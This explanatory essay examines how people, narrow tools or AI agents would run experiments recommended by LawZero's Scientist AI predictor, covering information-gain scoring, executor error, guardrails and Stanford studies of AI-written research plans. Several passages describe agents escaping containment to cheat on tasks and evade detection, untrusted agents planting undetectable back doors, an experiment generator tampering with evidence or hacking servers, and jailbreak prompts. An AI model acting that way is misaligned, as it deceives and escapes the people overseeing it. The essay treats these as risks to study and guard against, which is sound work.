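# Human and narrow-tool execution of experiments specified by a predictive AI

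## Who does what in an experiment that an AI predictor recommends

An AI predictor is a system whose only output is probabilities for the answers to questions. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, it returns a number such as 0.05. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to build such a system, the Scientist AI. One intended use is research, including research on AI. A predictor can help choose an experiment, but it cannot start a training job or pick up a pipette. People or ordinary software have to do the rest, and the quality of their work limits the quality of the result.

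Suppose two theories compete to explain why chat models deceive their users. In the first, a model learns to deceive from text in which characters lie. In the second, such text makes no difference, and deception comes from later training that rewards answers people like. A predictor gives the theories equal odds and recommends a small experiment to test them. It proposes fine-tuning (further training) one copy of a small language model on 10,000 ordinary dialogues and a second copy on the same dialogues with a lying character written into a tenth of them, then comparing how often each copy deceives. The first theory predicts a difference between the copies, and the second predicts none.

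Between that idea and a finding lie five jobs:

1. Proposing the experiment. Someone or something has to pick this comparison over the many others that bear on the two theories.
2. Writing the specification, the description from which someone else can run the experiment. "A small language model" has to become a named model and version. The specification also needs two dataset files, a learning rate, a number of repeats with different random seeds, a set of test questions and a rule for what counts as deception.
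3. Running it. The executor (the person, machine or program that does this job) starts the training jobs, restarts the ones that crash, puts the test questions to both copies and saves the answers.
4. Analysing the data. Someone applies the rule for deception to thousands of answers, decides how to count refusals and half-truths, and works out whether 14% against 9% is more than the scatter between seeds.
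5. Deciding what to do next: repeat the run, believe it, drop the line of work, or ask for another recommendation.

Only the first job clearly belongs to the predictor, and even there another component has to turn probabilities into a choice among experiments. The wish to settle the question also has to come from outside the predictor, in this case from people who want to know why chat models deceive. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, describes a similar case in which two theories fit all past observations equally well. The system it describes would average over both theories, with no drive to find out which is right.

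### Predictors and agents

An agent chooses actions to bring about some outcomes and not others. A predictor may hold a great deal of information about agents without being one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honest forecasts of agents' actions and their consequences from forecasts made to influence what happens.

In the deception experiment, the predictor estimates how likely it is that the second copy will deceive more often than the first. If the first theory makes that 90% likely, and the second leaves it to chance at 50%, then giving the theories equal odds produces an answer of 70%. The calculation doesn't depend on which result anyone would like. By contrast, an agent whose goal was to be right could make its own forecast come true by recommending test questions on which the second copy was bound to look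 worse. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Scientist AI, divides agency into three pillars, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues give a range of examples: a weighing scale can only display a weight, a chess-playing robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.

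Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it selects moves that lead to winning. A program that learns to label photographs lacks it if its training score depends only on the probability it gave to the correct label, but it would acquire a preference if mistakes on one kind of photograph counted double. A language model that has only learned the statistics of human text has no goals of its own by this definition, but training on human approval usually gives it some. Even without that training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and get the text that a person with that goal would probably have written.

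The third pillar, intelligence, covers knowledge and the ability to learn, remember and reason. The Scientist AI is supposed to have plenty of it.

Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that the dangers they describe require all three pillars, so removing any one would deal with most of the ways people could lose control of an AI. They restrict two, affordances and goal-directedness, for a margin of safety. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues made a weaker claim, that removing a pillar "substantially reduces" the risk. The weaker claim seems better, at least for affordances, because a system that only answers questions still acts on the world through the people who use its answers, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledged. If a laboratory ran every recommended experiment without reading it first, the laboratory's computers would effectively be the predictor's affordances.

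A lot therefore depends on the predictor having no goals, which in turn depends on how it is trained. Training is consequence-invariant when it never rewards or selects a model for what happens after people use its predictions. This rule applies to scoring the model, updating it and choosing among its saved versions. Suppose the deception experiment finds a gap of five percentage points. The laboratory may add that result to a larger dataset and train a new predictor on it, as one more observation to explain. It may not reward the current predictor because the experiment came out well. Nor may it train ten predictors, test them all and keep the one whose recommendations led to the most publishable results, since that could select a predictor that steers outcomes as readily as one that predicts them accurately. The predictor can still learn to predict what would happen if a laboratory acted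 on its answer, as long as nobody trains it to favor one outcome over another.

How far does this get? Bengio and colleagues prove a bound in the 2026 paper. Call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind a guardrail (a check that blocks an output when its estimated probability of harm is too high), would raise the odds of some named harm past a set limit. Then at any point in training

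probability of having a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they miss the training target. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Consequence-invariance is the reason to expect *C* to be small, because training then contains no direct signal towards the dangerous predictors. The algebra is short and sound, but nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly, and the case for both being small is a plausibility argument. The paper also grants that strict consequence-invariance is hard to certify from a model's behaviour alone. The bound does not cover honest mistakes from lack of data, deliberate misuse, the safety of larger systems built around the predictor, or whether the engineer loaded the right dataset.

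### What happens when the work changes hands

If the predictor cannot act, someone else must run the experiment, so it passes from one party to another at least once and often several times. Each handover is a chance to check the work. A researcher who turns the recommendation into a specification might notice that the dialogues with liars are also longer, so a difference between the copies could come from length rather than lying. She can fix that in an afternoon, before anyone spends money on computing, or she can refuse to run the experiment.

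Each handover can also introduce errors. The engineer has to pick a learning rate if the specification gives none, and two graders may apply different definitions of deception if it defines the term loosely. The experiment that is run then differs from the one specified, which is a loss of specification fidelity. An execution fault is a mistake in running, measuring or analysing that makes the recorded result misleading. For example, if a script loads the first dataset twice, both copies of the model train on the same dialogues and deceive about equally often, so the result gives false support to the theory that lying characters make no difference.

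Written descriptions of AI experiments routinely leave gaps of this kind. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), who train AI systems to replicate research papers, observe that replication typically reveals details that the original left underspecified. They add that filling in these details takes much the same hypothesis-driven exploration as open-ended research. If that is right, the second and third jobs are harder than they look, and "just running" an experiment takes a good deal of judgement.

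An error in running the experiment can also affect the predictor through its training data. LawZero's design sorts that data into direct observations, such as measurements and the outputs of executed programs, and records that somebody claimed something. The Scientist AI is meant to take the observations as true and to weigh the claims by the reliability of their source. If the result of the botched run is recorded as a measurement, "the two copies deceived equally often" becomes a fact that every later theory has to fit. Recording it as "the laboratory reported that the two copies deceived equally often" would leave room for the possibility that the laboratory made a mistake. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues record information from most sources as claims by default, but they exempt direct measurements and executed computations, which are mostly what a fine-tuning experiment produces.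 They acknowledge that some observations will be misrecorded, and recommend data-quality checks and more abstention where safety is at stake.

### Three kinds of executor

The most obvious choice to run the experiment is a person. A competent researcher can work from an incomplete specification, notice when a result makes no sense, and stop. But people are slow, and they tend to fill gaps in the specification without recording how. They are also agents, with careers to advance and theories they favour. Giving them the experiment therefore moves the system's agency to people, whom colleagues, employers and courts have some experience in dealing with.

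A narrow tool is software or machinery that carries out one kind of task by fixed rules and does not learn from results. For the deception experiment, it could be a program that reads a settings file, launches the training jobs listed there and saves the scores. It has no stake in the outcome and follows the same rules every time. But someone has to specify every detail beforehand, and the tool will train a model on an empty dataset unless someone has written a check for that.

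Narrow tools in this sense differ from what Bengio and colleagues in 2025 called narrow agentic AIs, which are learned systems that pursue goals within one domain, such as driving a car or operating robotic equipment for drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues thought these systems might be safe enough to operate if their abilities and available actions stayed within that domain, but they noted that several of them might collude.

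The third possible executor is a general AI agent, which the arrangement exists to avoid using. Such an agent is appealing because it works fast and, unlike a narrow tool, can fill in missing details itself. One example is Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that Falck and colleagues trained to replicate papers. It uses other AI agents, specialised in writing code, as its tools.

The 2025 paper argues against using an untrusted agent to help with research on how to build safe AI, because the agent may fool the people it works for, for instance by proposing code with a back door that they cannot detect. In the deception experiment, the agent would be training and grading models on the same behaviour that people worry about in the agent itself. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, points to incidents in the preceding months in which agents escaped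 their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to evade detection. These incidents bear directly on the choice of executor, because running an experiment from a specification is also an assigned task. They show that agents can behave this way, but not how often an agent with a tight specification and few permissions would.

LawZero does not rule agents out entirely. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of its safety case, assigns any actions to separate, auditable code with a guardrail, and describes agentic extensions as current research. This surrounding code is the scaffold: ordinary program code that decides when to query a model and what to do with the answers. The 2026 paper allows a scaffold to call on an untrusted agent with the predictor as its guardrail, and accepts that the whole system may then be an agent even though the predictor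 is not. (Whether a fixed program that keeps querying a predictor and running its proposals already amounts to an agent is a harder question.)

### Whether anyone has tried it with a real predictor

LawZero has not published any experiment run on the recommendation of its own predictor. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers. Two are the 2025 proposal and the non-technical overview. The third reports experiments, but on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, testing whether they could detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The safety paper of July 2026 leaves empirical validation to future work. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the Scientist AI at scale, which suggests that the system is still being built. According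 to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine piece from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and they will first be used as guardrails on other AI systems. Any role in recommending experiments would come later.

So the evidence has to come from stand-ins for the predictor. In most of the cases that follow, the stand-in is an ordinary language model, and people, narrow tools or agents carry out what it proposes. Such models have usually been trained with rewards for pleasing people, which consequence-invariant training forbids. The cases can therefore show how well the division of labour works, but not that a purpose-built predictor would be safe.

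## The Scientist AI proposal: the predictor picks experiments and people run them

In a short passage near the end of the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a cycle for doing research with the Scientist AI. It begins with existing data. For the question of why chat models deceive, that would mean published evaluations, training records and many papers. The Scientist AI uses the data to build a distribution over theories, which is a set of possible explanations with a probability attached to each. It then samples experiments that should help to tell the theories apart. People perform or simulate those experiments, the results join the data, and the cycle starts again.

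A theory's probability depends on how well it fits the data and how short its description is. Each extra bit of description halves its starting weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts at 1/1,024 of the rival's weight and must fit the data better to catch up. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the distribution over them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the methods for doing this only on theories that cover a single domain and are short enough for a fairly small network to write out. A good theory of why chat models deceive may well be longer than those.

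The Scientist AI proposal gives one sentence to the step in which people run the experiment. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from Bengio's group, is just as brief. It describes a similar loop for finding drugs and materials, and mentions that robots could help with the experiments. This brevity is understandable in machine learning papers, but it leaves in place an apparent assumption that the laboratory follows the specification exactly. Dropping that assumption can change which experiment the predictor should recommend.

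### How many bits an experiment is worth

Bengio and colleagues call an experiment informative if its result is likely to reduce uncertainty over the theories. This uncertainty is measured in bits. Two equally likely theories leave one bit of uncertainty, and a result that raises the probability of one theory to 90% reduces it to about 0.47 bits.

The expected information gain of an experiment *x* is the average reduction:

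EIG(*x*) = Σ P(*T*) × P(*y* | *T*, *x*) × log₂ [ P(*y* | *T*, *x*) / P(*y* | *x*) ]

The sum runs over every theory *T* and every possible result *y*. P(*T*) is the current probability of the theory, and P(*y* | *T*, *x*) is the probability of the result if that theory is true and someone runs experiment *x*. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the result averaged over all the theories. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a review of the field, treats the sum as the mutual information between theory and result, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

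The earlier example gave two explanations of deception. The imitation theory is that deception comes from text in which characters lie, and the approval theory is that it comes from training that rewards answers people like. Each theory has a probability of 0.5, and all the numbers that follow are invented.

Experiment X is a stricter version of the fine-tuning comparison. It uses more random seeds, and the result counts as positive only if the copy trained on lying characters deceives more often by at least a margin the researchers fixed in advance. The probability of a positive result is 0.9 under the imitation theory and 0.1 under the approval theory.

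Experiment Y requires no training. Someone takes a model whose developer has published copies from before and after the approval training, and checks whether the earlier copy deceives. The probability of a positive result is 0.85 under the imitation theory and 0.15 under the approval theory.

Averaged over the two theories, X comes out positive half the time. If the imitation theory is true, a positive result has a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and its base-2 logarithm is 0.85 bits. A negative result, which would be misleading, has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which gives −2.32 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or 0.53 bits. The approval theory gives the same figure by symmetry, so X yields 0.53 bits on average. The same calculation gives 0.39 bits for Y, so X looks like the better experiment.

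The looser version of the comparison, with 90% under one theory and 50% under the other, would yield only 0.15 bits. Most of X's value therefore comes from two details in the specification, the seeds and the margin.

Expected gain is an average over possible results, so a single result can increase uncertainty. *JADAI* (2025), a paper on automated experimental design, distinguishes expected gain from realised gain, the change in uncertainty after a particular result. Suppose the imitation theory already stood at 90% and X came back negative. The two theories would return to even odds, and uncertainty would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. A research manager who funded experiments to gain certainty would call this one a failure, although it had corrected an overconfident belief.

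The formula also leaves out cost and harm. Two runs of Y, on two independent models, would yield 0.60 bits in total, so a laboratory that could run Y for less than half the price of X should probably run Y twice instead of X.

### Training one network to score experiments and another to propose them

A person can score two candidate experiments on paper, but there are far too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training two more neural networks. An information-gain estimator approximates an experiment's score from its specification. An experiment generator produces specifications and learns from the estimator which ones score well.

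The estimator learns from simulated experiments. Each training example takes three draws:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment, say X.
2. The Scientist AI draws a relevant theory from its distribution, say the imitation theory.
3. It then draws a result, on the assumption that this theory is true and that somebody has run X. Nine times out of ten the result is positive.

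The Scientist AI supplies the two probabilities in the ratio, and the logarithm of the ratio is the estimator's target output. For X, the target is 0.85 in most of the simulations and −2.32 in the rest. The estimator cannot match both, because its input includes only the specification and not the simulated result. Jain and colleagues describe the standard approach, which is to train a network to minimise its squared error on such scattered targets, so that it learns their average. Here the average is 0.53, which is the expected information gain.

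Computing the sum directly would be slow. *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark for automated experimental design, uses a common method that simulates many results and then, for each one, draws a further batch of theories to estimate that result's overall probability. With a thousand results and a thousand theories for each, scoring one experiment takes a million evaluations. The Scientist AI should be able to skip the inner batch because its predictor already averages over theories. After training, the estimator can score a new specification in one pass.

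The generator is a GFlowNet (generative flow network), a model trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a score. If X and Y were the only experiments, a GFlowNet trained on their scores would return X about 58% of the time and Y about 42%, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return X every time. Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability rise with the information gain, so the generator could favour the highest-scoring experiments more strongly than this.

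Jain and colleagues argue that a varied set of good candidates is safer than the single highest-scoring one, because a score is usually an imperfect stand-in for what scientists want. Variety also helps a laboratory that runs many experiments at once. After one run of X, a second run adds only 0.21 bits on average, because the first has already provided most of the information. A batch of ten near-copies of X would waste most of the computing budget.

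All of this training happens in simulation, before anyone starts a real job. This costs little and keeps the laboratory's results out of the generator's training, but the scores depend entirely on the predictor's simulation of the laboratory.

### When the laboratory makes mistakes

Suppose one run of X in five goes wrong without anyone noticing, and the recorded result is then no better than a coin flip. This is plausible because X involves two datasets, several seeds and dozens of training jobs. Under the imitation theory, the chance of a recorded positive falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82. Under the approval theory, it rises to 0.18. The expected information gain from X drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32, which makes Y the better choice at 0.39, provided its own runs go to plan. Y is better whenever more than one run of X in eight goes wrong.

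Other kinds of mistake cost different amounts:

| Experiment and how its runs go | Positive under the imitation theory | Positive under the approval theory | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, every run goes to plan | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.53 bits |
| X, one run in five fails and the executor reports the failure | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.42 bits |
| Y, every run goes to plan | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.39 bits |
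| X, one run in five wrongly comes out negative | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.34 bits |
| X, one run in five returns a coin flip | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.32 bits |

If the executor reports its failures, X stays ahead of Y even though a fifth of the runs produce nothing. A check that turned silent failures into reported ones would add 0.08 to 0.10 bits per run. For a training job, the check might be a few lines of code that compare the two datasets before training starts. A script that loads the same dataset twice, as in the earlier example, produces the false negatives in the fourth row. If the predictor accounted for this fault, a positive result would still be strong evidence for the imitation theory. A negative result would lower the theory's probability only to 23%, compared with 10% for a negative result from a reliable laboratory.

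So the predictor must model its executor. In the formula, P(*y* | *T*, *x*) must be the probability that this particular laboratory will record the result, mistakes included. *BoxingGym* cautions more generally that expected information gain measures an experiment's value on the assumption that the model of its outcomes is true. A laboratory cannot ensure that this assumption holds, whereas a benchmark can because it generates its own data.

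Existing statistical methods can account for the chance that a run went wrong. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* allows for nuisance parameters, quantities that a model needs but that nobody is trying to learn about. Whether a run went wrong is one such quantity, so the predictor can average over it when choosing an experiment and when interpreting the result.

Leaving it out spoils the choice of experiment and also makes the predictor's conclusions too certain. After three positive results in a row from X, a predictor that assumed perfect runs would give the imitation theory a probability of 99.9%. If there was a one-in-five chance that a bug in the shared code had turned the whole series into coin flips, the right figure is 96%, and the chance of being wrong is about thirty times what the predictor calculated. Repeating a run helps against random slips but much less against a bug that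 every run shares.

The predictor could learn failure rates from records of past runs. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect the training data to include records of past tool use, from which the predictor can learn to anticipate what tools will return. The same should work for laboratories and training pipelines if they keep records of failed runs as well as successful ones. A new executor will have no such records. The specification also needs to name whoever or whatever will run the experiment, because the estimator's only input is the specification, and without that detail a careful laboratory and a careless one would get the same score.

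Jain and colleagues note that laboratory measurements of how tightly the same molecule binds can differ by orders of magnitude because of noise and differences in technique. They give no comparable figure for AI experiments.

### Sending the results back

Once people have run X, consequence-invariant training allows the result to reach the Scientist AI only as part of a larger dataset for a later training run, never as a reward. Bengio and colleagues hold the dataset fixed within each run, so anything that happens after the predictor gives its answers counts as the future for that run, and the predictor may only forecast it.

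A negative result from X should lead the next predictor to lower its probability for the imitation theory from 50% to about 10%, or to a less extreme figure if it allows for botched runs. A positive result would have raised the probability by the same amount. A reward would also change a later predictor, but it would do so by marking the recommendation of X as good or bad, which training on the result as an observation does not do.

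A reward would have to score some results higher than others. If the laboratory rewarded certainty, for example, a predictor would receive less reward whenever an experiment undermined a popular theory. Over many rounds, training would favour predictors that recommended experiments likely to confirm their existing predictions.

This arrangement depends on people recording results fairly. A laboratory that records its clear positive results and leaves out the messy ones will train the next predictor on biased data, even though it gives no one a reward. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the data to steer what the predictor later causes, and they exclude such attacks from their analysis. They think this steering would be hard to do on purpose and very unlikely to happen by accident. That seems reasonable for steering toward a particular harm, but ordinary publication bias requires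 no such intent, and it would distort the predictor's probabilities even if it never made the predictor dangerous.

The route is also slow. Until the next training run, the predictor has no record that anyone has run X, so it will keep scoring X at 0.53 bits when a repeat would gain only 0.21, and X will stay at the top of the list. A person would spot this immediately in the deception example, but it would be much harder to see among thousands of overlapping experiments.

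A laboratory could avoid the delay by putting the new result into the query, so that the predictor answers on the assumption that X came out negative. The 2026 paper permits something close to this for tools. The predictor may condition on their outputs, but imported documents must first be sorted into observations and claims. In 2025, however, Bengio and colleagues warned that feeding new observations and the system's own outputs into successive queries could turn it into an agent, an objection discussed later with fixed programs. A laboratory following the proposal would have to choose between waiting for a training run and accepting that risk.

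### Experiments that tamper with the evidence

The predictor gets no reward for what happens in the laboratory, but the experiment generator aims for a high estimated information gain. Bengio and colleagues saw a danger that a system designing experiments might try to tamper with the sources of its information.

Crude forgery would not raise an experiment's value, at least if the predictor models it correctly. Suppose a specification contained a line that made the grading script print "positive" whatever the models did. A positive result would then be certain under both theories, so the ratio in the formula would be 1, its logarithm would be 0, and the experiment would have no value.

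Problems are more likely where the estimator is wrong. Among millions of possible specifications it will overrate some, and a generator that learns from its scores will propose those too often. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar failure in systems that plan with an overconfident model of the world and discover "false treasures" that exist only in the model. They hope to avoid it by having the model consider many theories, so that its predictions stay uncertain where data are scarce. Sampling a variety of experiments should also help, because it keeps one overrated specification from dominating the programme.

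Some interference would be informative, though. Breaking into another company's servers to read its unpublished evaluations might almost completely settle the question of deception. When two theories are equally likely, an experiment can yield at most 1 bit, and the break-in might yield close to that. The formula has no term that would lower the break-in's score.

As a precaution, the 2025 paper proposes that the designers exclude hacking from the allowed experiments and have the system treat its own computations as outside the imagined world where the experiment takes place. A plan to alter the predictor's code would then have no target in that world.

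This works more naturally for chemistry than for AI research. A chemical reaction can happen in a world without the predictor, but a fine-tuning job may share a computing cluster with it. Someone will also eventually want to run an experiment on the predictor itself, and the designers can't leave its computations out of the imagined world when those computations are what the experiment studies. Excluding hacking also requires defining it, because reading a public training log is ordinary research, while reading a private one may be a crime.

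By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were relying more on training the predictor so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences. They also required it to forecast what would follow if somebody released a given answer, treating the release as an action that can alter the future but not the past. This seems an improvement for experiments. If the graders in the deception experiment read a forecast that the second copy will lie more often, they may well mark its ambiguous answers as lies. A predictor that made forecasts as if they had no effect would miss this, while one that could foresee it might give a different forecast. Alternatively, the laboratory could keep the forecast from the graders.

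The 2026 proof covers the predictor alone. It gives no assurance about an experiment generator that learns from a score.

### When the specification itself does harm

Any answer can cause harm through the people who act on it. An experiment specification can do so more directly than most answers, because its purpose is to get someone to act.

One danger is that the specified experiment requires people to build an agent. If the research question is how a highly capable agent behaves when nobody is watching it, the most informative experiment may be to build one and stop watching. That experiment could easily score higher under the formula than a cautious study of smaller models, even if nobody involved intends harm. The user may also ask for an agent directly. In an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in April 2026 for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Bengio explained that people could turn an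 honest predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal. Bengio presented this as a route to safer agents, but less careful people could ask the same questions.

A hidden flaw in the code is harder for people to catch. The specification of an AI experiment is largely code, and a training script of several thousand lines can contain a mistake that leaves a network connection open or switches off a monitor. A predictor that really has no goals has no motive to plant a back door, as an untrusted agent might, but it can still make mistakes. In a system that used the predictor only to score proposals, another model would write the code, and the concern about deliberate flaws would fully apply.

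Bengio and colleagues reply that a guardrail could screen experiments as they are generated. The Scientist AI would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the probability that an experiment violates at least one of them, and block the experiment if that probability passes a threshold. Suppose a rule forbids experiments that produce a model that could escape the laboratory's control. The rule could be read to cover only models with internet access, or more broadly to cover any model able to get that access for itself. If the broader reading is plausible, the guardrail should block an experiment that builds an agent and leaves it alone, no matter how much information the experiment is expected to yield.

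The 2026 paper defines the threshold more exactly. Its guardrail would compare the odds of a named harm if the laboratory receives the specification with the odds if it doesn't. With a threshold of 0.1 on the increase in the natural logarithm of the odds, a specification could raise the odds of harm by up to about 10%. The guardrail checks only for harms that people have named beforehand.

A research programme consists of many experiments, and small increases in the risk of harm can build up. If fifty specifications each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.09, every one would pass, but if the increases added together, the final odds would be 90 times the starting odds. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the total, and acknowledge that anyone deploying the system would have to establish how the individual increases combine. That could be very difficult for AI research, because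 the danger of one experiment often depends on what the others have already made possible.

The other reply is to use a second instance of the Scientist AI as a checker. It would not change the first instance's prediction, only judge whether showing it to people might cause harm. By design, two identical queries to the same predictor return the same answer, so the checker is useful only if it is given a different question. The first instance estimates how likely X is to come out positive, and the second estimates how likely it is that running this particular code will let something escape.

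Dividing the work between two instances of one network is useful, but both have the same training and the same blind spots. Two independent reviewers who each missed one flaw in twenty would together miss one in 400, whereas two copies of the network might miss the same one in twenty. A checker with different training data would catch more, but the 2026 proof covers only a single predictor that screens its own answers. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of several interacting predictors to future work.

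The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, queries that an attacker has written to mislead the predictor, or hazards that the available data are too limited to reveal.

In these cases, protection has to come from outside the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Scientist AI as one component of a wider system that combines its predictions with independent verification and operational controls. In the deception experiment, an engineer who had no part in writing the script could test it on a machine with no network connection, and someone other than the person who requested the experiment could decide whether to run it.

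## Researchers carrying out AI-written machine-learning projects

The Scientist AI proposal assumes that people can run the experiments an AI specifies. Two linked studies from Stanford University come close to testing this, though they used an ordinary language model instead of the predictor. Experts first scored more than a hundred research plans that nobody had run. Researchers then turned 43 such plans into finished projects, and reviewers scored the results.

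### The plans on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 experts in natural language processing to write one research idea each. All the ideas were about prompting, which means finding better ways to instruct a language model without training it further. One person can afford to run such a project.

An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, produced the competing ideas. For each topic, it looked up papers and generated 4,000 rough ideas. It discarded near-copies, which left only about 200, and ranked those by comparing them in pairs.

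The people and the agent filled in the same template, which had a problem statement, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan, sample inputs and outputs, and a fallback in case the method failed. A language model rewrote every plan in one style so that reviewers could not easily tell who had written it. The human plans averaged about 900 words and the AI plans about 1,200. The plans specified the experiments loosely and contained no code.

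Seventy-nine reviewers scored the plans from 1 to 10. They rated the AI plans more novel than the human plans (5.64 against 4.84), and the difference held whether Si and colleagues analyzed the scores by review, idea or reviewer. The AI plans scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

These scores are not very reliable. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half, the two halves agreed on the best and worst ideas 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The human writers were also not at their best, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot. And reviewers seem to have cared little about whether anyone could carry out a plan. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and barely with feasibility (0.10), although some complained that AI plans were vague about implementation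 or misused datasets.

### The same plans after 100 hours of work

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human plans and 24 of the AI plans. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random plan from among them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. The researchers had three months, earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and delivered their code and a four-page paper. They spent 103 hours on average. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also did not know the source of the plans, wrote 181 reviews.

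The AI plans started ahead on all four measures that the two studies share, and finished behind on all four:

| Measure (1–10) | Human plans, before and after | Change | AI plans, before and after | Change | p-value for the difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78, 4.73 | −1.05 | 0.025 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65, 3.90 | −1.76 | 0.001 |
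| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00, 4.13 | −1.88 | 0.003 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38, 3.41 | −1.98 | 0.004 |

Reviewers assessed effectiveness before the run by guessing whether the method would beat existing ones, and afterwards by judging whether it had.

The p-values are calculated with each plan as one data point and corrected for testing four measures at once. In two-sided t-tests on the scores themselves, the AI plans scored significantly higher before execution (p between 0.001 and 0.035), and there was no significant difference afterwards (p of 0.175 or more). If every review is treated as a separate data point, the human projects score significantly higher after execution on every measure except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same paper are hardly independent. So, as Si and colleagues acknowledge, the study gives good evidence that the AI plans' scores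 fell further than the human plans' scores, but much weaker evidence that they ended up lower.

Reviewers' scores for the written plans also failed to predict which projects would do well, so a laboratory choosing among the AI plans might have done as well picking at random as following the reviewers. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the AI plans and 0.16 for the human ones. For excitement among the AI plans it was −0.32, but with 24 projects a correlation has to reach about 0.40 in either direction to be statistically significant.

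None of these scores measures information gain. A careful project that shows a promising method to be useless will score low on effectiveness, yet it may provide more information than a success that everyone expected. The study's record of how executors changed the plans is more useful than the scores to anyone designing a predictor.

### What the executors changed

The rules let executors change experimental details but not the proposed method. Executors listed every change they wanted to make, and Si and colleagues checked the lists. One executor found a plan so vague that running it meant inventing the details of the method. Si and colleagues ended that project and left it out of the results. This is reasonable for comparing ideas, but it leaves out the kind of failure that a laboratory running experiments specified by a predictive AI would most want to count.

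Si and colleagues sorted the remaining changes by type:

| What the executor changed | 19 human plans | 24 AI plans |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 11 | 18 |
| Metrics (what the experiment measures) | 5 | 13 |
| Human evaluation replaced by automatic | 0 | 6 |
| Models | 10 | 12 |
| Hyperparameters (settings such as the number of runs) | 7 | 7 |
| Baselines (existing methods used for comparison) | 6 | 4 |
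| Analyses | 4 | 7 |
| Prompt wording | 13 | 7 |
| Average per plan | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The average number of changes per plan is similar for AI and human plans, but the types of changes differ. Executors of human plans most often had to supply the wording of prompts. Executors of AI plans did this less often but made more changes to datasets, metrics and human evaluation, about 1.5 per plan compared with 0.8 for human plans.

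Some of these changes were optional improvements, such as an extra dataset, but others were unavoidable. One AI plan called for a dataset of ethical dilemmas that, according to Si and colleagues, does not exist. Another proposed a baseline that requires access to a model's internals, but the models it was meant for do not provide that access. A third aimed to reduce stereotyping but used factual accuracy as its main measure, so the executor measured bias instead.

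AI plans also tended to ask for large panels of experts or native speakers, which executors could not afford. Ratings by native speakers were a large part of why the first reviewers were excited about the plan "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting". The executor used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved without human ratings.

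Reviewers scored how faithfully the finished papers followed the plans, giving an average of 6.5 out of 10 for the human plans and 6.4 for the AI ones. On the review form, a 6 means that the core idea is intact but the implementation and setup have changed notably. These scores directly measure specification fidelity, and they are not very high for skilled, paid executors who were told to change as little as possible.

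In one of the AI safety projects, the executor's repair to the plan led to the paper's most striking test. The plan, Adversarial Scenario Extrapolation, was to have a model imagine how a request might be part of an attack, and work out defences, before answering. It named three datasets, but the executor noticed that the plan's example, a request for bomb-making instructions, had more to do with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules), and suggested adding a jailbreak dataset. The finished paper dropped one of the three datasets and added 20,000 jailbreak prompts. In the test using these prompts, harmful answers from the model GPT-4o fell from 584 to 45.

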